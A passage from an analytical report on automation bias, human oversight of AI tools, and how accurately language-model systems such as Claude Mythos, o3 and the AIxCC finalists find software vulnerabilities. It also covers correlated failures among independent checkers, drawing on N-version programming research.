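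Doctors respond similarly to wrong advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors were randomly assigned to receive either ordinary advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85% with the ordinary advice and 73% with the errors. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

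There is much less evidence about people who review code or investigate security alerts. The closest experiment is still the one by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. A radiologist looking for one small abnormality in a large image has a fairly similar job to a reviewer looking for one bad line in a large program, so the medical results are a reasonable guide until someone runs better trials. But a code reviewer who doubts the tool's output can often check it immediately by running the program, while a radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy.

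### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects people while they are using a tool. Long use might also leave them worse at working without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

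That is a fall of about a fifth within months among experienced doctors. This seems very fast for a loss of skill, and the study was not randomised, so other causes are possible. The patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. The study covered 1,443 examinations and needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

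If the effect is real, it matters for tool requirements because the break-even formula in the first section assumes that the tool keeps working. A firm whose reviewers have lost their skill is also exposed when the tool is unavailable or the code contains a kind of fault the tool can't detect. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring firms to have staff review some code without the tool every month, which would also show whether their catch rate was falling.

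### The Swedish trial

AI can improve screening considerably, as the large Swedish trial MASAI has shown. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the normal practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

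The detection rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists also did 44% less reading with AI. Its headline is wrong about interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. They were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026), though chance could explain the difference.

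The detection rate may overstate the benefit of AI. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which turn up later. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the detection rate would have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers.

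Most of the additional cancers, then, would not have been diagnosed within the next two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have done harm, and finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Interval cancers in the AI group less often had unfavourable characteristics, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), and this gives some reason for optimism. Later rounds of screening should show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. The trial has already shown that radiologists using AI can do much less reading without missing more of the cancers that appear soon afterwards.

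Among other differences from the American experience with CAD, the software was much better. It was trained on large collections of mammograms to assess an entire examination, while the older programs put up to four marks on an average examination and left the radiologist to decide which ones mattered.

The Swedish clinics also used the software to decide how many people would read each mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes this use, triage, from AI that replaces one of two readers and AI that advises a radiologist during the reading. Advice gives the most scope for automation bias. The Swedish radiologists did get advice, because they could see the risk scores, but the system also assigned a second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. American clinics generally added CAD to a single radiologist's work and changed little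 else.

Under this arrangement, if the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist sees the image, and that radiologist knows the score is low. The results of Alberdi and colleagues suggest that such cancers would be easy to miss. The trial can't rule out such misses for individual patients, but if they had happened often, interval cancers should have become more common, and they didn't.

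How clinics use the software may matter as much as the software itself. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes an English trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with the older CAD could match two readers without it. One reader with CAD detected 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers detected 87.7%. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%. So software that brought no measurable benefit to American clinics may have been an adequate substitute for a second reader in England, where it had a defined role and the programme measured the results.

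The Swedish researchers tested the software with real patients and radiologists before recommending wide use, so their results include any effects of automation bias. Congress, by contrast, paid for CAD based on evidence about what the software could mark. A trial on the Swedish scale takes several years, and a regulator worried about AI-enabled attacks can't always wait that long. A staged introduction, like the one suggested for static analysis, would take less time and still give a fair comparison.

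### Requiring human oversight

Rules about AI often address the risk of error by requiring a person to oversee the system, and the British financial authorities' November practices are a recent example. The experiments above suggest this is a weak safeguard. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that automation bias can reduce people's ability to oversee AI.

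Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then give agencies an excuse to use algorithms that they could not otherwise defend. For example, an agency can buy a program that predicts reoffending, even if it is too unreliable to decide who goes to jail, and point out that a judge makes the final decision. If the judge usually follows the program, the safeguard does little except make the purchase look responsible. When a prediction turns out badly, the judge takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

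Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The mammography research supports the first half of Green's argument quite well, but the second half is harder to test. A radiologist always had the final say over CAD, which may have made the software seem harmless and the payment easy to approve, but nobody has shown that Congress would have acted differently without that safeguard. Weak oversight may also be better than none. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the AI's wrong suggestions, all of which would have stood if the AI had decided alone.

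Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers do badly because firms give them poor conditions. They propose better training, more accountability and a different workflow, and some evidence supports each.

Training seems to work best when it includes the tool's mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with help from a fault-diagnosis program. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. General instruction may be less useful, given how the doctors in Pakistan performed after their 20-hour course.

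Explaining the AI's reasoning, a popular idea, has had disappointing results so far. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, researchers varied how much explanation radiologists received with each suggestion, and tried to make some of them more sceptical of AI beforehand. Neither did much to stop radiologists from following incorrect suggestions.

Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with a simulated flying task in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias. Many firms, however, hold reviewers accountable for how quickly they finish. A bank that counts the alerts each analyst closes in a day gives its analysts a reason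 to agree with the tool.

Green's argument shows that accountability also has limits. An analyst with two minutes for each alert and no access to the code can't do a proper check even under threat of blame, so the threat only determines in advance who will take responsibility for the failure.

The best evidence is for changing the workflow, as in the Swedish trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system that checked their notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They formed their own view before they saw any advice, so they had less opportunity to copy it. They could still have come to rely on the absence of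 warnings, although the net effect was good. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

Reviewing before seeing the software's output is not enough by itself, since many radiologists who used CAD also looked at the image before they turned on the marks. Tufano and colleagues propose hiding the automated review until the developer has submitted one. This is stricter because it leaves a record, so a manager can compare the two reviews over time and see whether the developer's catch rate is falling.

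A regulator can ask firms to measure how often oversight changes outcomes. A firm could occasionally insert a false result into its reviewers' ordinary work, such as a clean report on code with a planted vulnerability, and count how many they catch. The firm should not describe their approval as a safeguard if they catch 5%, but it has much better grounds for doing so if they catch 60%, and can then use the figure to estimate how many faults remain.

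## How accurately language models find software vulnerabilities

The AI tools that regulators now want firms to consider are mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code. How well they find vulnerabilities depends heavily on the task. Researchers first asked models to label pieces of code as vulnerable or safe, and as late as 2024 the models were nearly useless at this. Developers have since let models search a whole program and run it to confirm suspected faults. Models working this way have found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades.

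### Labelling code as vulnerable or safe

To measure how well a model labels code as vulnerable or safe, researchers need thousands of examples with known answers, and they usually take them from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. If a fix changed five functions, the researchers mark the old version of all five as vulnerable. Often only one was vulnerable, and the developers adjusted the other four to work with the corrected function.

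*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 functions marked as vulnerable in CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection, and found that only 24% were. In four collections that researchers had labelled automatically, the share correctly marked was between 25% and 60%. The collections also contained duplicates. In one, 18.9% of the test examples were exact copies of training examples, so a model could get them right from memory. Wrong labels probably inflated scores too, because the same mistakes appeared in the training and test examples, and a model got credit for repeating them.

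Ding and colleagues built a collection called PrimeVul with no such copies, far more accurate labels, and test examples that were all newer than the training examples. StarCoder2, a model with an F1 score of 68.26% on an older collection called BigVul, scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are correct, and is low if either is low. Some of the drop came from training the model on BigVul and testing it on PrimeVul, but even after training on PrimeVul it scored only 18.05%.

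Accuracy, another popular measure, did not show how poorly the models detected vulnerabilities, because about 97% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are safe. A program that called every function safe would be about 97% accurate and find no vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues therefore allowed each model to raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of the safe functions and measured the share of vulnerable functions it missed. StarCoder2 missed about 90%. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so StarCoder2 found about 72 of the vulnerable functions and raised at most 126 false alarms.

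In the hardest test, models had to label both a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which often differ by a line or two. StarCoder2 labelled both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, then among the best models available, did no better than random guessing, even when told to reason step by step.

These scores are too old to judge a 2026 model by. But newer models than those Ding and colleagues tested also raise false alarms on repaired code. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, cites independent tests of models similar to Claude Mythos. In those tests, models that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already fixed. Labelling a function by itself is also artificial, because its safety often depends on a check elsewhere in the program.

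### Proving a fault by running the program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers set up the other task. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code for possible bugs, runs the program to test them, and repeats this as needed. It then reports either no bug or a bug and an input that triggers it. A final copy reads each bug report and filters out the trivial ones.

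For many faults, a separate tool called AddressSanitizer can check whether the model is right. It watches the program's memory and raises an error if the program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. If the model has misunderstood the code, the input it wrote to trigger the fault won't set off the error, and there is nothing to report. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

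Causing an error proves that a fault exists, but failing to cause one doesn't prove that the program has no faults. Proving that by testing would require trying every possible input in every state the program can reach, which is impossible for almost any useful program. FFmpeg, which handles video for a large share of the internet, had a vulnerability for 16 years while people tested it with millions of randomly generated files, a technique called fuzzing. The results were accurate for the files tested, but they didn't rule out faults that other files could trigger. Mythos eventually found the vulnerability, but FFmpeg may still contain others.

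The error detector also detects only faults in how a program uses memory. If a bank's website lets one customer read another's statements, nothing crashes, and somebody has to decide what the program should have done. Models do find faults like this, and the vulnerabilities Anthropic has published include several that let an outsider get past a login. But when these faults can't be confirmed automatically, people have to do more of the checking and are likely to see more false alarms.

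### The AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025

Detection rates are hard to obtain for this second task because nobody knows how many faults a real program contains. The US defence research agency DARPA avoided this problem by planting faults for a two-year competition. Competing systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition.

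In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%), compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. DARPA first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, which put the detection rate at 77%, and later corrected the number to 63.

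The 86% detection rate combines the results of seven competing systems, so a firm that bought one of them should expect a lower rate. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. Their detection rate for real vulnerabilities is unknown because nobody knows how many the code contained.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task could be finding a fault, repairing one or assessing a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total cost of the final as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different vulnerabilities, much more than $152, presumably because the systems often found the same faults. It is still less than a firm might pay for a few days of an expert's time, but it excludes the cost of the two years spent building the systems.

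Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists then used their systems on important open-source software and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. DARPA paid them up to $10,000 per project for this work.

### Claude Mythos and the missing detection rate

Carlini and colleagues first compared Mythos with its predecessors on about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data gets into a program) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They ran each model once on each entry point and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 runs, grade 2 in about 100 and grade 3 in one. Mythos caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5.

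By then Mythos was getting close to the top score on most of Anthropic's older benchmarks. Those benchmarks also had a version of PrimeVul's copying problem, because a model that rediscovers a known vulnerability may have memorized it in training. The researchers therefore had Mythos look for vulnerabilities that nobody knew about, which it could not have memorized. This gave good evidence that Mythos finds a great many vulnerabilities in real software, but no figure for the share it misses, because nobody knows how many there are.

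Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Mythos came first on two newer academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both measure how well a model turns a vulnerability into a working attack. That ability matters a lot for judging the threat, but the benchmarks don't measure what share of a bank's own faults a scan will find.

False alarms are easier to count. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of what its models have found in open-source software since November 2025 and pays six outside security firms to check the findings.

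| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as valid. By comparison, when Charoenwet and colleagues checked static analysers' warnings by hand, they found only 7% relevant. The 94.2% rate may not hold for the other 31,590 findings, because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first. "Valid" is also defined broadly, and includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

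The models also overrate the severity of some faults. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as valid, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Schneier had complained that the public could not tell how often Mythos wrongly flagged code, because at the time Anthropic had published reviewers' verdicts on only 198 reports. The later figures largely resolve this for the reviewed findings, but they are less informative about the raw output a firm would get if it ran the model itself without Anthropic's filters.

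Some large users report similar success. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic chose which results to publish, so they are probably better than average, but selection alone would not easily explain counts this large.

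### Reports to the curl project

In February 2026, the maintainers of curl closed their reward scheme for vulnerability reports because they were receiving worthless reports written by AI. In March they went back to their old reporting system, without the rewards. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that made-up reports were no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as before AI, and almost all the reports showed signs of AI. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend.

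Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. If curl used to get 100 reports in some period, 5 of them real vulnerabilities, it would now get 200, about 31 of them real. That is six times as many vulnerabilities, but the maintainers must also read and reject 169 other reports, up from 95. Many of the 169 still describe an ordinary bug.

In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code for the project (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

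The scan found only one minor vulnerability in curl's 178,000 lines, but it probably missed others. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the next release, in late June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old. Some may have entered the code in the seven weeks after the scan, but it's unlikely that most of them did. If ten of the 18 were already there, the scan found a tenth of them. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl fixed 22 more in October, including the first rated high since 2023, though that one may have entered the code after the scan.

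Curl was a difficult target because, as Stenberg notes, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding months, so the easy faults were gone. But if a bank had received this report on its own software, its board would have learned only that a widely feared model had found one trivial vulnerability, and would have had no reason to expect 17 more by midsummer.

Other reviews of curl had similar results. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. By mid-June the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service, and immediately received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team found that five were vulnerabilities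 (all of low severity), 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The change recommended in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

The scanner identified a genuine problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside reviewers found. By curl's count, only 5 of the 45 reports (11%) described actual vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% figure slightly understates the scanner's accuracy. A firm could describe the same scan as finding 41 problems or 5 vulnerabilities, so a regulator who compares firms' totals needs to know which they counted.

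### The same question, asked 100 times

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can give different answers about the same code. Security researcher Sean Heelan measured this variation in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). Heelan had found a vulnerability by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. To see whether o3, an OpenAI model, could also find it, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it what kind of fault to look for, and ran the same request 100 times.

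The model found the vulnerability in 8 of the runs. In 66 it reported no bug, and in 28 it reported a bug that didn't exist. (These add up to 102, so at least one figure is slightly off.) A firm that ran the model once would probably have got a clean report on code with a serious fault.

Running it again helps a great deal. If each run is independent and finds the fault with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

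1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so for 30 runs at 8% each it is 1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.918

Thirty runs would therefore find the fault about 92% of the time. They would also produce about eight false reports and two or three correct ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

Heelan then gave o3 more of the same program, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. o3 found the fault in one of those runs. The next table shows how much difference this makes. The columns headed "risk left" assume that the code had a 30% chance of containing such a fault before the runs, and that no run found a real fault.

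| Number of runs | Chance of finding it, at 8% per run | Risk left | Chance of finding it, at 1% per run | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 57% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| 30 | 92% | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 63% | 14% |

These figures are imprecise. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Thirty runs would find the fault 71% of the time at the lower rate and 99% of the time at the higher one. The 1% rate is much less certain because it is based on a single success.

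A bigger difficulty is that the 8% is the detection rate for one fault. Suppose a program has ten faults, and a firm knows only that a run finds 8% of them on average. If the model has an 8% chance of finding each fault, 30 runs will find about nine of the ten. But if it has a 40% chance of finding each of two faults and no chance of finding the other eight, the average is still 8%. In that case 30 runs will find only those two, and so will 3,000. A firm that uses an average detection rate to predict the results of repeated runs can therefore greatly overestimate how many faults they will find.

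A model may have no chance of finding a fault because the faulty code isn't among the files it received, or because the fault breaks an unwritten convention, as the interpolation error in the first section did. Heelan asked only for faults in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, so all 200 runs provide very little evidence about any other kind. A different model may find faults that the first one can't, and the next section covers how often that happens.

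Extra runs sometimes uncover other vulnerabilities. Although o3 did very badly at finding the known fault in the 12,000 lines of code, Heelan noticed a similar, previously unknown vulnerability among its reports.

### What a record of AI testing has to say

Three firms could file identical records stating that AI testing was carried out and found nothing. The first might have run a model once, and the second 30 times on well-chosen extracts. With a fault like Heelan's, the first firm would still have a 28% chance of a serious vulnerability and the second a 3% chance. The third might have run the model once on a larger chunk of code and learned practically nothing.

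The number of runs means little unless the model is also known. In Heelan's test, one slightly older Anthropic model found the fault in 3 of 100 runs and another found it in none, so 30 runs of the weaker one would have been far less likely to find it than 30 runs of o3. The record also has to include which code the runs covered, because runs on different parts of a program do not repeat the same search. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos about 1,000 times on OpenBSD to find its 27-year-old fault and several dozen others, but each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, so any one file may have had only a run or two.

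Searching every file repeatedly is expensive. The OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000, or about $20 a run. The run that found the old fault cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. At $20 a run, searching 1,000 files 30 times each would cost $600,000. Most firms will have to choose which files to search repeatedly and which to search once or not at all. That is reasonable, and ranking the files first, as Anthropic does, is a sensible way to choose. But a supervisor needs to see those choices to know what a clean report covers.

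### The software around the model

Heelan's two experiments used the same model, o3, to look for the same fault with very similar instructions. The success rate fell from 8% to 1% when the model was given more code. In a commercial product, a program called a harness or scaffold controls which code the model sees, how many copies run, what tools they can use and who checks their reports. Two products built on the same model can therefore perform very differently, so a supervisor needs to know about the harness as well as the model.

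Using a better model still improves results. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos and Opus 4.6 on the same projects and entry points, and Mythos caused far more crashes, and more severe ones. Firms told the FCA that their results depended less on the model than on the tools and expertise around it. Heelan's results fit that only partly, because changing the model also raised the success rate from 0% to 8%.

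AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, says in its own report that it found six of the 18 vulnerabilities in curl's June release, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. This could mean that a good harness helps more than a better model, or that AISLE spent longer, since it had been examining curl for months.

Firms don't have to build a harness from scratch. Anthropic offers one to qualifying customers, and Cisco has published the specification for its own. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* series includes an article on designing harnesses for cyber defence, so at least one regulator has recognised that the choice of model isn't all that matters. A small firm that just pastes its code into a chatbot is closer to Heelan's experiment than to Anthropic's, and it probably won't repeat the search 100 times as Heelan did.

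### More findings than people can check

Once a model can find thousands of faults, people struggle to review, report and patch them fast enough. By November, about 28,000 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's tally had neither had outside review nor been sent to a maintainer. More than 4,000 others had passed review but not reached maintainers, partly because reviewers had no time to report them and partly because some were already known. Maintainers had patched 12% of the vulnerabilities sent to them. A serious vulnerability takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

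In the spring of 2026, curl's maintainers received more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was already working 50 hours a week, and spent almost all of that time checking claims, writing fixes and drafting public notices. The reports are hard to skim because models write hundreds of lines where a person would have written a paragraph. In July the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month to recover. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. It accepts that attackers will sometimes learn of a fault before there is a fix. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

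Maintainers also can't dismiss the reports, because some of them are correct. Stenberg has rejected advice to "ignore the slop", arguing that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

People also check reports less carefully when they are tired. While testing o3, Heelan learned from one of its reports on the second vulnerability that the fix he had proposed for the one he found himself was inadequate. Some of the earlier reports had included the same point, while others had repeated his mistake. Heelan doubted that he would have read each report carefully enough to notice, because so many were false. A firm that generates more reports than it can read may therefore miss a correct answer it has paid for.

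Firms can patch their own code faster than volunteers can patch open-source code. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. This is encouraging for a regulator that wants banks to scan software they wrote themselves and have staff to maintain.

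If a regulator requires 1,000 brokers to scan their systems, many will scan the same copy of shared components such as curl, and curl's few maintainers could receive the same finding hundreds of times. Stenberg already gets detailed duplicate reports from people who use similar tools. A regulator could reduce this by having firms pool their findings on shared components and check for an existing report before they send a new one, ideally with a tested fix. It could also count payments to maintainers as part of a firm's security work. Few firms currently make such payments voluntarily. No company became a paying customer of curl during the July pause, even though curl kept supporting its paying customers throughout.

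## Whether separate checkers miss the same faults

A second AI model is worth running over the same code only if it finds faults the first one missed. If two checks miss the same faults more often than they would by chance, their failures are correlated, and the second check adds less than its detection rate suggests. The best-known evidence of this is 40 years old and comes from human programmers.

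### One specification, 27 programs

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg.

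John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson had removed the ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version.

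The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. The students had done well. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs.

If the versions had failed independently at those individual rates, two or more should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a particular Irvine program failed on all of them too. If those two programs had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

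Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. That is correct in theory, but it goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

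Voting still helped a great deal. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three versions that voted failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment was small, that the testing was inadequate and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, with six programs in six languages. The teams in that experiment removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

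In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had never tested for independence. The team had counted identical faults, but independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different. They added that their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, and that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as they had.

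A more interesting objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its versions give the *same* wrong answer. If they fail in different ways, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has still failed. The objection doesn't apply to fault-finding tools, because when two tools miss the same fault, neither reports it and there is no disagreement to detect.

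Knight and Leveson drew a narrow conclusion from one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience. They said that nobody should assume versions fail independently, and that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts. This conclusion has held up well. Interest in using multiple versions has revived, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), because language models have made it inexpensive to write many versions of a program.

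### Why independent checkers still miss the same faults

The students' programs could have had correlated failures even if the students had not copied each other or had the same teachers. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that this can happen with separately developed programs. Its argument is about programs and inputs, but it applies equally well to checkers and faults.

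Take all the checkers that people might build for some job. For each fault *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the share of those checkers that would miss it. An obvious fault has a low *m* and a subtle one has a high *m*. Now pick two checkers at random, with no influence on each other. For any given fault, the chance that both miss it is *m*(*x*) × *m*(*x*). Averaging over all the faults gives

P(both miss) = mean of *m*² = (mean of *m*)² + variance of *m*

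The first term on the right is the simple estimate, the product of the two checkers' overall miss rates. The second term measures how much the faults differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so the true figure is at least as high as the simple estimate. The two are equal only if every fault is equally hard to find, which is unrealistic.

Suppose checkers miss half of the faults 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Each checker misses 50% of faults overall, so multiplying suggests that two will both miss 25%. In fact they both miss 1% of the easy faults and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. The variance of 0.16 accounts for the difference. Adding more checkers helps surprisingly little:

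| Number of checkers | Faults all would miss if failures were independent | Faults all actually miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

A fault that the first checker misses is probably a hard one, so the second checker has an 82% chance of missing it too. The same is likely when one checker is a person, so reviewers and a tool together would probably miss more than the 20% in the first section's example.

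A regulator can't ensure that two checks fail independently just by making firms buy from two unconnected vendors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers have to measure how often two versions fail together, and can't simply multiply two failure rates of one in 1,000 to claim one in a million. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability the most critical systems need.

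### Checkers that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both checkers come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if a manager deliberately makes them different, for example by imposing different languages or test methods. Each method then has its own miss rate for each fault, *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*), and

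P(both miss) = mean of *a* × mean of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

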